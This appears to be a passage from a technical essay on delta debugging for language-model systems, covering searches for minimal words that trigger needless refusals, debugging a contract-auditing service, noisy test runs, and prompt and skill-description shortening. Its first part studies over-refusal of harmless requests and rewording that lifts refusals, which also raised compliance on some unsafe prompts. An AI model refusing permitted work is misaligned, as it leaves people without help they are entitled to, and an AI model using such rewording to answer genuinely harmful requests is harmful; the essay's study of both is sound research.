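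Leave-one-out and DDOR use similar resources, but leave-one-out searches for single words that are necessary for the refusal, while DDOR searches for a set of words that is sufficient for it. A user who wants an answer needs to know the necessary words. With one trigger, as in the Python question, the two methods should agree.

Yuan and colleagues tested scoring methods on a benchmark in which annotators marked the words in each prompt that may cause a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, masking one token at a time identified the marked words with an accuracy of 0.71. SHAP, which averages a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens, reached 0.82. One possible reason for the gap is that masking one token at a time misses redundant triggers. However, these figures measure agreement with the annotators, and the model may have reacted to a word that nobody marked.

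### Repair as a measure of coverage

To repair a prompt, DDOR gives it to GPT-4o together with the fragment and asks for a new version in which only the fragment changes. If the target model then answers, changing the fragment was enough. If it still refuses, the cause may lie partly in the rest of the prompt. The repair rate is therefore a rough measure of how often the search finds everything that has to change. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the rate for rewriting the whole prompt (all figures are percentages of refused prompts):

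| Model | OR-Bench, fragment | OR-Bench, whole prompt | XSTest, fragment | XSTest, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.1 | 50.1 | 72.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.6 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.4 | 72.4 | 92.3 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.9 | 59.1 | 87.1 | 80.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 57.0 | 73.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| Average | 52.0 | 63.9 | 86.4 | 82.8 |

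On OR-Bench, rewriting the fragment repaired 51.96% of refusals on average, leaving about 48% unrepaired. Rewriting the whole prompt still left 36% unrepaired, so the difference of about 12 points is a better estimate of what the search missed than the full 48%. The estimate is rough because a full rewrite can get an answer by changing the request. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, prompts with a rewritten fragment scored 0.89 and fully rewritten ones 0.83, a relative difference of 7.01%.

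On XSTest, the fragment method was 3.6 points ahead. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the shorter prompts, where one fragment covers most of the triggers. This is plausible, but the XSTest percentages appear to be fractions of very small numbers. DeepSeek's two rates, for example, match 12 and 10 prompts out of 13. If the other rates also come from such small counts, the whole advantage comes from about four prompts out of 120.

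Some of the OR-Bench refusals may also not have been needless. In a separate check, experts labelled 150 prompts from OR-Bench's supposedly harmless hard set and 150 from its toxic set. The error rates that Zhou and colleagues report imply that the experts judged 56 of the 150 "harmless" prompts harmful. If a similar share of the refused prompts in the repair experiment were harmful, many of those refusals were correct, and getting the model to answer those prompts should not count as a repair.

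Zhou and colleagues argue that a harmful request stays harmful after such a rewrite, so models will still refuse it, but they tested their repairs only on benchmarks of supposedly safe prompts. Yuan and colleagues tested rewording on both safe and unsafe prompts with four Llama models. Compliance rose by 3.9 to 10.7 points on safe prompts and by 1.5 to 4.2 points on unsafe ones.

The last repair test used a complete product, the coding assistant Aider, running on GPT-5-mini. DDOR generated 482 harmless programming requests, each built around fragments from earlier searches, two by default. Aider refused 191 of the requests, and rewriting the fragments that the new search returned repaired 121 of those, or 63%. Some of the 70 failures may therefore have contained a second trigger that the search did not return. Because the requests were built from these fragments, the 40% refusal rate is a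 poor estimate of how often Aider refuses ordinary programmers.

### When the reason for the refusal changes

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can have several minimal triggers and that DDOR returns only one. They argue that a full list would take too many calls, that one trigger is enough to build new tests from, and that a single consistent result per prompt makes models easier to compare. A more awkward limit, which they also acknowledge, is that a model may refuse the trigger alone for a different reason than it refused the full prompt.

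Software testers call this change of cause *slippage*. For *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, Holmes, Groce and Alipour planted pairs of bugs in a small program and reduced 7,500 failing tests. In about 8% of cases, the reduced test detected different bugs from the original. In tests of Mozilla's JavaScript engine, the rate was 3 in 113, although an earlier study with a more aggressive reducer had estimated 23%. *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (2022) names slippage as one of the main challenges in building a reducer for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

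This is probably more common with prompts, since DDOR often cuts a question down to a word or two. By its second test, the Python question has become "How do I kill a", which no longer mentions a computer program. Suppose a different model interprets this use of "kill" correctly but refuses the full question as a possible attempt to switch off monitoring software. It may still refuse "How do I kill a", now as a question about violence. The search again returns "kill", but changing the word to "terminate" doesn't help, because the full question is still about stopping the process.

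DDOR's test generation shows how much the surrounding words matter. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless requests around fragments that Qwen3-30B had refused when given alone. If refusal were monotone, Qwen3-30B would have refused all of these requests. It refused 29.55% of the 352 requests built around one fragment and 37.91% of the 984 built around two. GPT-4o could rearrange the words of a fragment, so this isn't an exact test of monotonicity. Still, refusal of a fragment alone is weak evidence that the model will refuse a longer prompt containing it.

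Innocent text can also push a prompt towards refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small models refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts opened with a claim of professional authority. If adding such a claim causes a refusal, a search that narrows the prompt to its most alarming phrase will discard the claim.

### Putting the context back

DDOR's repair step partly checks for drift, because it changes the fragment and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. If the model answers when "terminate" replaces "kill", then "kill" mattered in the full question. If the model still refuses, either the prompt has another trigger, the model refused the fragment for a different reason, or the new wording is still too close to the old.

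Adding the removed words back to the fragment in steps can help to separate these explanations. The model that suspects tampering refuses "How do I kill a", answers "How do I kill a python process", and refuses the full question. Since the refusal disappears and then returns, the first refusal probably has a different cause from the last. With two redundant triggers and no drift, the refusal would persist at every step. Persistence does not prove that the cause stayed the same, however, because one cause can replace another with no answered prompt in between.

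This check needs few extra calls. The model already refused every shortened prompt that the search accepted, so only the large deletions need checking. In the Python example, the only large deletion is the first cut, from 11 words to five, and one or two calls would be enough to check it.

A stricter test, like the one Zeller and Hildebrandt used for NROFF, can prevent some drift during the search. For refusals, the test could require the stated reason to stay the same. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) correctly identified the type of reason in 93.5% of 77 human-labelled replies, and the service supplies a reason for the Claude models in *GlobeBench*. This test does not work when a model gives no reason.

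Holmes and colleagues instead ran the reduction more than once. One method masks parts of the first result before searching again, and the other repeats the search in a random order. When a reduction had lost one of the planted bugs, masking recovered it in 56% of cases and random order in 33%. In the three JavaScript cases, masking recovered no bugs and random order recovered one. Either method could also find a second trigger in a prompt. On OR-Bench, another search would take about 18 more calls per prompt. Rewriting both fragments would then show how much of the 12-point repair gap comes from triggers the first search missed.

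## A contract-auditing system whose answers vary between runs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has been developing an internal service that checks whether staff have entered the terms of signed contracts correctly. An analyst reads a contract and types its terms into a website, which stores them in a configuration file. A language model receives the audit instructions, the contract and the stored data. For each term, it outputs MATCH, DIFFERENCE (the term is in both the contract and the stored data but differs between them) or MISSING (the term is in only one). Zhu, Mansur and colleagues used delta debugging to find out why the service sometimes gave wrong answers, in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (2026).

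The refusal searches used prompts of about a dozen words. One faulty input to the contract service had 29,516 tokens, and some of the service's errors appeared in only some runs of the same input.

### Tags that the model has to cite

To shorten the search, Zhu and colleagues first have the model name the spans it relies on. Their tool wraps each sentence or paragraph in a pair of tags, which they call *semantic markers*. Each tag is a short code, such as 40272ea, that the tool computes from the enclosed text with a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. The researchers also instruct the model to quote the relevant spans, with their tags, as it reasons towards its answer.

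A program can check each quoted passage by hashing it again. If the model has altered or invented the passage, the new hash will almost certainly differ from the tag. However, identical passages get the same tag, so if a file contains the same table twice, the citation doesn't show which copy the model read.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well models handle the tags by having 11 models answer 12 questions ten times each. Depending on the model, between 97.5% and 100% of the quotes had the same meaning as the tagged text. Word-for-word accuracy was up to 15.9 percentage points lower, mainly because models left out the term at the start of a definition. Models can therefore copy tags reliably, but this doesn't show that they cite the text that determined their answer.

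The tags and the extra instruction also change the input. An investigator should first check that the tagged version still produces the error, since otherwise the search has no error to trace.

### The account-number error

During early development, engineers tried the service on dummy contracts. It kept reporting a DIFFERENCE between account numbers that were in fact the same. The input had 502 tagged paragraphs, and the model's reply cited 21 of them. A search over those 21 took 28 runs and left three:

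- an instruction saying that a "12-digit account ID should strictly match"
- a passage of the contract with the account number
- the matching entry in the stored data.

The instruction did not account for hyphens, so the model treated 1111-2222-3333 and 111122223333 as different numbers. The developers rewrote the instruction and added examples with hyphens, and the error disappeared. When Zhu and colleagues later gave the coding agent Amazon Q Developer CLI the full input, the three paragraphs and the wrong answer, it proposed much the same correction in a 36-token patch.

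Only one of the three paragraphs was at fault. The other two remained because the model can't report a difference without two numbers to compare.

Repeated binary splitting, the group-testing method with a guaranteed limit, would need at most 31 tests to find three necessary spans among 502, and at most 19 among 21. By that measure, starting from the citations avoids about a dozen tests. It also means an engineer doesn't have to mask hundreds of other paragraphs.

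The limit of 31 tests is too low for a search that actually masks text. If the investigator masks the paragraph that defines the answer DIFFERENCE, the wrong answer will probably disappear, so that paragraph counts as necessary too. With ten necessary spans, the limit rises to 101 tests. The investigator could leave such paragraphs unmasked, but the fault in this case was in the instructions, so leaving all of them unmasked would have hidden it.

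### Whether the model cites what it uses

Zhu and colleagues tested the citations on FamilyTree, a benchmark of invented families. The text defines relations such as "cousin" and states who is whose parent and who is married to whom. A question can require combining up to five of these facts. They recorded which spans a model cited, changed the text and asked again, ten times for each version.

| Text given to the model | Correct answers, range over 11 models |
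|---|---|
| Everything | 71.7–100% |
| Everything except the cited spans | 0–23.3% |
| Only the cited spans | 100% |
| The cited spans and part of the rest | 78.3–100% |
| Nothing | 0% |

With the cited spans removed, ten of the models each answered at most 5% of questions correctly. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 23.3% correctly by following a longer route through the family tree to the same answer. The input was redundant in these cases, since facts the model had not cited were also sufficient for the answer.

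Two models answered more accurately from the cited spans alone than from the full text. Nova Lite's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 100%, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 88.3% to 100%. Correctness was therefore not monotone for these models, because adding irrelevant facts could stop them from giving the right answer.

The benchmark makes it easy for a model to cite the text it used, because the families are invented. The model can't answer from memory, and a correct answer more or less requires the facts a careful reader would cite. In debugging, however, the answer is wrong, and the model may not have used the text it cites. Abbas and colleagues found that some claims came from memory even though the passages contained the fact.

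In one FamilyTree experiment that did involve wrong answers, Zhu and colleagues planted false relationships in a text of 42 spans (16 definitions and 26 relationships). The model cited 13 spans in reaching its wrong answer. The search reduced these to a 1-minimal set of seven, which included the planted errors even though the questions did not ask about them directly. The engineer still has to read all seven spans to find the false ones, because a wrong answer reached in several steps also depends on true facts.

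The model had cited six spans that the search could remove. Unneeded citations like these add only a few tests, but the search never tests a responsible span that the model doesn't cite.

Two tests on the input can reveal such a gap:

1. Keep only the cited spans. If the error disappears, something uncited contributes to it.
2. Remove all the cited spans. If the error persists, the remaining text can cause it without them.

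In the account-number case, the second test would have run the service on the other 481 paragraphs. In the staff file, a model might cite only the memo in paragraph 88. The system would still answer "15 days" without the memo, so the employer would know to search the uncited paragraphs as well.

### Pre-filling the reply is not masking

The search over cited spans has a second weakness in how Zhu and colleagues test a subset. They write the beginning of the model's reply themselves, quoting only the chosen spans, and let the model continue. Developers call this *pre-filling*.

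The example is a question about AWS's documentation. The model's answer is wrong: it states that a function must belong to the same account as the software image it runs from, and it cites five sentences. The model gives the right answer when its reply begins with only the first two of those sentences, but repeats the mistake when the reply begins with only the third, an outdated rule about accounts.

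As far as their description shows, the input stays the same, so the model still receives the spans left out of the reply. This can mislead the search in two ways. The model may use one of those spans without citing it, so that the search drops a span that contributes to the error, or a quotation at the start of the reply may increase a span's influence. For example, if paragraph 120 of the staff file withdraws the memo, a model may normally follow the withdrawal, but a reply that opens by quoting only the memo could still go on to say "15 days".

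The three paragraphs about account numbers were therefore enough to steer the model to the wrong answer, but only with the other 499 still in the input, so this doesn't show that the three are a sufficient set. The repair is better evidence that the instruction caused the error, because the error went away when the developers changed the input itself.

Pre-filling has also become less widely available. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it as a powerful technique. Anthropic's current API reference, *Create a Message*, still describes it but adds that some models return an error. According to a change log from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), no Claude model from version 4.6 onwards supports it, whether accessed directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud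 services. Anthropic confirms the error for Claude Fable 5.1 and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

That leaves the Claude 4.5 models. The interface reference gives end dates for two of the three, Sonnet 4.5 (November 2026) and Opus 4.5 (January 2027). People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can still pre-fill, since they control all the text the model continues.

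The citations may be harder to interpret on newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it replies, so any tags in the reply are a later account of that reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the service might decline requests that push the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply. Asking for sources alone may not trigger a refusal, but if the search scored a declined request as 0, it would wrongly count the error as gone.

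Masking has none of these restrictions, and it tests what the input does rather than what a prepared reply does.

### How repeated runs reduce errors

A single run of either kind of test can mislead, because randomness can make the error appear on a subset that doesn't normally cause it, or disappear on one that does. Setting the *temperature* to zero, the least random setting, doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues note that most popular models still vary at this setting. Some services no longer accept it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets a temperature can return an error.

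Zhu and colleagues therefore run each subset N times and set f(S) = 1 only if the error occurs in more than K of those runs. They don't give the values of K and N for the account-number search, or say whether its 28 runs include repeats. The account-number error was consistent, so the search may have needed few repeats.

Repeating each test matters a great deal when the error is less consistent. Suppose each run gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a search needs 28 tests. The table shows the effect of deciding each test by a majority of repeated runs.

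| Runs per test | Chance that a given test is wrong | Chance of at least one wrong test in 28 | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 28 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 55% | 84 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 21% | 140 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 7% | 196 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 252 |

The 95% is 1 − 0.9²⁸. With five runs per test, the majority is wrong only if at least three runs are wrong, which has a probability of 0.00856. The chance of at least one wrong verdict in 28 tests is then 1 − (1 − 0.00856)²⁸, or about 21%. An investigator can stop each test as soon as three runs agree, which gives the same verdicts and reduces the expected total from 140 runs to about 93.

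### Why one early error can ruin the search

A false 1 does far more damage than a false 0 because ddmin never restores a paragraph it has discarded. Suppose the cited paragraphs are numbered 1 to 21 and the three that matter are 2, 9 and 17. The first test keeps paragraphs 1 to 10 and should return 0, because paragraph 17 is missing. If the model answers DIFFERENCE anyway, perhaps because it misreads a digit, ddmin keeps only paragraphs 1 to 10 as candidates and discards the rest, including paragraph 17.

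From then on, every test should return 0, because no subset of the ten paragraphs contains all three that matter. If the remaining tests were all correct, the search would end with ten paragraphs it could not reduce. But that would take dozens of tests, and with a 10% error rate at least one would almost certainly return another false 1. The search would then discard more text and could end with a short, plausible set unrelated to the error.

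After a false 0, the search keeps text that it could have removed. It may remove that text later, when it divides the input more finely. If it doesn't, the result is too long but still contains the cause.

This suggests using most of the repeats to check results of 1. One rule is to accept a 1 only after three runs in a row show the error, and to record a 0 at the first run that doesn't. If 22 of the 28 tests should return 0 and six should return 1, this rule takes about 41 runs, and the chance of recording at least one false 1 is about 2%. However, each true 1 has a 27% chance of being recorded as 0, so the search may need extra tests or return a longer set.

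### An algorithm for unreliable tests

Zhu and colleagues adapted ND3MIN, a search method from *Minimizing GUI Event Traces* (Clapp, Bastani and colleagues, 2016). Clapp and colleagues wanted to shorten random sequences of 500 taps that opened a particular screen in an Android app. Apps don't always behave the same way between runs. One food-delivery app asked for the user's address on about half of fresh starts, which moved the button that the next tap had to hit.

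ND3MIN follows the steps of ddmin but accepts a shortened sequence only if it works in at least 18 of 20 runs. A sequence that works half the time has about a 0.02% chance of passing this test. The test also often rejects good sequences, since one that works 90% of the time fails about a third of the time. The final sequences averaged between four and five taps for popular apps and about three for open-source ones.

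To avoid running every candidate sequence 20 times, Clapp and colleagues stop testing a sequence after its third failure, when it can no longer reach 18 successes. They also run 15 simulated phones at once and prioritize the sequences that have done best so far. In one example with three candidates, this finds a successful sequence in two rounds, while testing them one after another would take four.

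Even 20 runs don't make the whole search reliable. By their estimate, a sequence that passes has a better than 95% chance of working at least 85% of the time. After 20 such decisions, a simple lower bound on the chance that all were right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They therefore run the final sequence another 20 times. New runs matter because the search selects sequences that did well, some of them by luck.

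The same check would show that the set of paragraphs in the account-number example is meaningless. The set might have passed one test by chance, but it would produce the error in only about two of 20 new runs.

Random tests also weaken the guarantee of 1-minimality. Let p(S) be the probability that the behaviour occurs in one run on S, and let b be the rate that the investigator requires. Clapp and colleagues call a result S *approximately 1-minimal* if p(S) is at least b − ε, for a small margin ε, and removing any single element brings the probability below b. They need the margin because distinguishing b from a rate just below it can take arbitrarily many runs. Because errors accumulate over a search, they can't guarantee that ND3MIN's result meets even this weaker definition. The final 20 runs check only the first condition, and Clapp and colleagues separately estimate the probability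 that the second holds.

Repeating a test corrects only for variation between runs. If a judging model misreads the same kind of reply every time, or the service misinterprets every input with a missing heading, 20 runs will produce the same wrong verdict.

### When the full input fails only sometimes

The right value of K depends on how often the *full* input fails. If the contract service makes a certain error in 40% of runs, a set of five runs will include three or more failures only 32% of the time. An investigator using majority rule would usually conclude that the full input doesn't produce the error, and would not start the search.

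If irrelevant text never produces this error, one failure in five runs is enough evidence. Setting K = 0 then detects the 40% error in 92% of tests. But if irrelevant text produces the same wrong answer in 10% of runs, then in 41% of tests this rule gives a false 1. It therefore helps to run the full input and a fully masked one about 20 times each before a search, to estimate the two error rates and see whether any threshold can separate them at a practical N.

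A yes-or-no rule also hides partial effects. If removing a paragraph reduces the failure rate from 80% to 60%, a majority vote over five runs will usually return 1 both times, and the paragraph will look irrelevant.

### Scoring spans by which runs cite them

Once the consistent errors were gone, the contract service had an intermittent one. Some contracts commit a customer to spending certain amounts by certain dates. The service extracted these commitments correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Zhu and colleagues ran the unchanged input ten times, instead of halving it, and compared the citations.

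They had no answer key for every contract, so they counted the most frequent answer as correct and the others as failures. Each span s then gets a *suspiciousness score*:

score(s) = (share of failing runs that cite s) − (share of passing runs that cite s).

The score ranges from −1 to 1. If all four failing runs cite a paragraph and two of the six passing runs do, its score is 4/4 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Text with a high score may mislead the model, and in failing runs the model tends to overlook text with a strongly negative score.

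Masking has trouble locating text that the model fails to use. When a run fails because the model doesn't use a paragraph, deleting that paragraph won't stop the failure and may make the successful runs fail too. The citations can show the difference between successful and failed runs without any change to the input.

The ten runs fell into three groups, and the most common sequence of citations appeared in six runs. The two spans that stood out were the instruction "Locate commitment section in the main contract or in the contract amendments" and the passage of the main contract containing the commitment. An amendment overrides the main contract, but the instruction didn't include this rule. When both documents contained amounts, the model sometimes used the outdated amounts from the main contract.

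Amazon's coding agent received the five highest-scoring spans and proposed a 37-token rule giving amendments precedence. With the rule added, all ten new runs gave the right answer with identical citations. If the service were still right only 60% of the time, the chance of ten correct runs would be 0.6%, so the improvement is very likely real. However, a service that still made an error in one run out of ten would pass this check 35% of the time.

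The method needs only ten runs however long the input is, but it has three weaknesses. The most obvious is that it relies on a majority vote, and the majority can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the score with the question about AWS accounts, to which seven runs answer "yes" and three "no", and they count "yes" as passing. In their earlier version of the same example, "yes" was the mistake. If "no" is the right answer here too, every score has the wrong sign, and the spans that lead to the right answer look the most suspicious. An engineer should look up the right answer for at least one case before trusting the scores.

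The second is chance. If a span is cited in four of ten runs for reasons unrelated to the failures, there is a 1 in 210 probability that those are exactly the four failed runs, which would give the span a perfect score of 1. Among 50 such spans, the probability that at least one does this is about 21%.

Third, something else can cause both the citation and the answer. A model that has already arrived at the old amounts will cite the main contract to support them. The scores are best used to shortlist spans, which an investigator can then test by masking or editing them.

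### Comparing whole sets of answers

Rauba and colleagues have a method that doesn't need to label any answer as right or wrong. *Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (DBSA) measures whether a change to the prompt moves the answers further than they already vary by themselves. For each word, it works like this:

1. Replace the word with a synonym. GPT-4 suggests several, and the method tries each.
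2. Collect about 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the changed one, and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Calculate the *energy distance* between the two groups, E = 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. B and C are the average distances within each group.
4. Shuffle the 80 answers into two random groups of 40 and calculate E again. Do this 500 times. The share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one is the *p-value*. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

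For a system with only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to E = 2(p − q)², where p is the error rate before the change and q is the rate after it. This assumes a distance of 1 between different answers and 0 between identical ones. If removing a paragraph cuts the rate of false DIFFERENCE answers from 90% to 30%, E is 0.72. If the rate falls from 60% to 40%, E is 0.08. DBSA here amounts to comparing two error rates. It is more useful for free text, where answers can change in many ways and no single rule would catch them all.

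Swapping synonyms tests the model's sensitivity to wording, so it can miss the instruction that causes an error. If "exactly" replaces "strictly" in the account-number rule, the service will probably still reject hyphens, and the word will score near zero even though its rule causes the error. Rauba and colleagues say their framework works with any change to the prompt, so an investigator trying to locate a fault can delete whole spans instead.

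The number of runs is the main obstacle. Testing three synonyms for each word in a 60-word prompt takes 7,240 runs if no word repeats, while deleting each of the 21 cited paragraphs in turn would take 880. Both methods would miss redundant causes.

Forty runs per version may still be too few to detect small effects. Standard formulas give about 95 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. When Rauba and colleagues varied the sample size, rankings fluctuated with few samples and settled with more.

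The p-values also need some care. If an investigator tests 100 irrelevant spans at the usual 5% level, about five will appear to matter. DBSA also averages the p-values for a word's different synonyms, and that average doesn't keep the 5% error rate. In a demonstration on a clinical note, none of the five highest-scoring words was significant at the 5% level, although a ranking alone would have made them look important.

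The rankings of words also differed greatly between models. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest between any two of the seven models was 0.44. Some of this difference is probably noise, because words with no real effect are ranked in random order. Even so, one model's ranking is a poor predictor of another's.

For the contract service, DBSA would be practical at the end of a search. Comparing the original input with three versions, each missing one suspect paragraph, takes 160 runs, 20 more than the 28-test search with five runs per test. DBSA would use these runs to estimate how much each paragraph raises the error rate, which a yes-or-no search can't measure.

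## How far a prompt can be cut: few-shot examples and agent skills

When engineers search for the cause of a fault, they use the short text that the search returns to make a repair, then discard it. The same algorithm can also shorten a prompt that works well. In that case, the search must preserve correct output, and the shortened prompt replaces the original, so anything wrongly removed stays missing.

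### Cutting a worked example

*Few-shot prompting* means putting solved examples into a prompt so that the model imitates them. Alfageeh and colleagues built DD-FSM, a tool that shortens such examples with ddmin. Their prompt teaches a model to turn requests for Python code into logic. The first example is a request for a function that adds consecutive numbers in a list. Its solution splits the request, P1, into six requirements, C1 to C6, followed by a logical expression in which P1 implies all six. The second example asks for the product instead of the sum, and its solution also notes how the two requests differ. The text has 1,749 characters.

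In each test, the model receives a shortened version of this text and two new tasks, or inquiries, with two requests each. The researchers compare its logical expressions with a baseline, which is the same model's output when it has the full text. Each test has one of three verdicts:

- *Preserved*: the expressions match the baseline on both inquiries, and match again on a repeat run.
- *Lost*: the model fails to produce two usable expressions for an inquiry.
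- *Unresolved*: the expressions differ from the baseline, or match it the first time but not on the repeat.

ddmin keeps a cut only when the verdict is "preserved", so the other two verdicts affect the search in the same way. Telling them apart still helps a reader of the log, because a model that has lost the format needs a different fix from one that keeps the format but gives another answer.

Alfageeh and colleagues ran the search on six models at two temperatures. They then ran each model ten more times with its own shortened prompt.

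| Model | Removed, temperature 0 | Removed, temperature 0.5 | All ten runs matched, temperature 0 | All ten runs matched, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 55.1% | yes | no |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 63.5% | 72.8% | yes | yes |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4% | 49.7% | no | yes |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 70.4% | 55.7% | yes | no |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3% | 84.3% | yes | no |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 79.8% | 78.4% | no | yes |

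The average removal was 65.3% of the characters. Larger models generally tolerated deeper cuts. A straight line fitted to the 12 results rises 4.3 percentage points for every ten billion parameters and accounts for 54% of the variation. Alfageeh and colleagues also report that a model's "family" accounts for 91%, but their family variable has a different value for each of the six models, so it can't separate family from size. Comparing gemma-2-9b-it with Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because the two are nearly the same size. Gemma's average removal was 16 percentage points higher.

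### What survived, and whether it was necessary

On average, the search removed 72.6% of the notes on how the requests relate, 50.6% of the logical expressions, 45.5% of the requirements and 42.6% of the request labels, such as P1. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that the labels, requirements and expressions are the "causal core" of the prompt, and that DD-FSM identifies which parts are causally necessary.

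These averages are weak evidence for a core, since the search also deleted around half of the proposed core. Calling it "necessary" is also too strong, because ddmin finds a sufficient set, and parts of a sufficient set may be replaceable by text outside it. The full text contains two solved examples in much the same format, and if a model can learn the format from either one, neither example's labels are necessary on their own.

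The search may have cut the relation notes so heavily because the test, as Alfageeh and colleagues describe it, compares only the logical expressions. A model that stopped writing relation notes would still pass, so nothing kept the search from deleting the part of the example that teaches the model to write them. The researchers advise prompt designers to leave such notes out, but that advice is safe only for people who don't want the notes in the output.

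The test is also strict because it rejects any output that differs from the baseline, even a better one. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning few-shot prompts can raise task performance. One of its pruned prompts is "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which is almost as odd as the remnants from input reduction.

### The same two inquiries again

At temperature 0, the shortened prompts for four of the six models matched the full prompt's results in all ten later runs. Qwen-2.5-72b listed one requirement too few for each of two requests. Mistral-Small-24B wrote one required expression in only one of ten runs, even though the search had required two matches in a row. Across both temperatures, five of the 12 shortened prompts did not always reproduce the baseline.

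One repeat run does little to protect a long search, because ddmin keeps a bad cut after a single lucky pass. Lucky passes are less likely at temperature 0, where outputs vary less, so something else may have changed between Mistral's search and the later runs.

Those ten runs reused the two inquiries from the search, so they measure how stable the result is but not whether it holds for other inquiries. Alfageeh and colleagues acknowledge that two inquiries are too few to show that a shortened prompt preserves the task in general.

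### Giving one model's minimal prompt to another

They also tested the shortened prompts on other models, using 30 pairs of a source model and a different receiving model. At temperature 0, 22 pairs produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. If the other eight count as zero, the average falls to 57%. At temperature 0.5, 28 pairs produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 75.1%.

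The prompts from gemma-2-9b-it (about 90 tokens) and Mistral-Small-24B (about 153 tokens) worked on all five other models at temperature 0, with average accuracies of 96.7% and 88.8%. The shortest prompt, about 29 tokens from Llama-3.3-70B, achieved 100% on that model but far less on the other five. Alfageeh and colleagues report its average on those five as about 49% in their results and 43% in their discussion. One of the five gave no usable output, but excluding it from one average wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because 49% over four models would be 39% over five.

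They conclude that a heavily shortened prompt relies on what its source model already tends to do. Qwen-2.5-32b's results fit this conclusion, since its temperature-0 prompt, about 63 tokens long, worked on no other model, while its temperature-0.5 prompt, about 97 tokens long, averaged 93.4%. But length can't be the whole explanation. Four of the five other models could use Qwen-2.5-72b's temperature-0 prompt, even though it was shorter than Qwen-2.5-32b's, going by the characters removed (353 characters against 518).

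Other research suggests that models differ in which parts of a text affect their answers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and removed one sentence at a time. For the median pair of models, one model's leaning towards yes or no accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences from one model's input accounted for only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. Part of the 72% comes from both models getting the right answer. Even so, a sentence that can be cut for one model may matter a good deal for another.

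Prompts tuned for accuracy rather than brevity also have mixed results when used on another model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned on one model raised another model's average score on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairs and lowered it in 16.

### Cutting the descriptions of agent skills

Coding agents are language models that can run commands and edit files. Many can load *skills*, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. Each skill has a short description and a longer body. The agent compares a user's request with the descriptions to choose the best match, a step called *routing*, and then loads that skill's body.

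Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillReducer*, examined 55,315 public skills and found that 26.4% had no description at all. Others had long ones full of features and phrases that a user might type. Their tool, SkillReducer, shortens the descriptions in four steps:

1. A language model splits the description into clauses, each with one idea relevant to routing.
2. ddmin deletes clauses. In each test, a second model sees the description among five others, in random order. Four belong to similar skills, and the fifth belongs to an invented skill that is easy to confuse with the right one. The test returns 1 only if the model picks the right skill for every query in a fixed set.
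3. A model rewords each surviving clause more briefly, and the tool keeps the new wording if the test still returns 1.
4. A real agent, Claude Code, receives the same queries with the new description installed. If it no longer loads the skill for a query that worked with the original description, the tool puts back up to three deleted clauses, choosing the most helpful one each time. If that fails, it restores the original.

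The search cut the description of a product marketing skill from 87 tokens to 32. It deleted a long list of trigger phrases and kept the list of topics, which was enough for the router to select the skill when it was needed.

The simulated router in step 2 takes about two seconds per call, which makes a search practical, but it accepted many descriptions that were too short for the real agent. The agent loaded 536 of 600 skills with their original descriptions. Of these 536, 252 (47%) also loaded with the shortened description, 245 needed some clauses restored, and 39 needed the full original text. Gao and colleagues report that routing survived in all 536 cases, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the procedure restores the original description as a last resort.

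Both routers also answered the same queries, all of which should lead to the skill. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the test never checks whether the agent leaves the skill unused when it should. Suppose a description reads "Answers questions about staff leave. Not for contractors." The second sentence doesn't help route an employee's question about leave, so ddmin will delete it, and the agent may then load the skill for contractors too. Adding a few contractor questions to the test, with "don't load this skill" as the right answer, would keep ddmin from deleting the sentence.

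A prompt is therefore minimal only for a particular model, test and set of inputs.

### What the compression saved

SkillReducer shortened skill descriptions by 48.0% on average. The reduction was 56.5% for the 171 skills that already had a description of more than 40 tokens. The other 429 had a shorter description or none, so SkillReducer first wrote one and then shortened it. The 44.6% reduction for this group is therefore relative to the tool's own draft.

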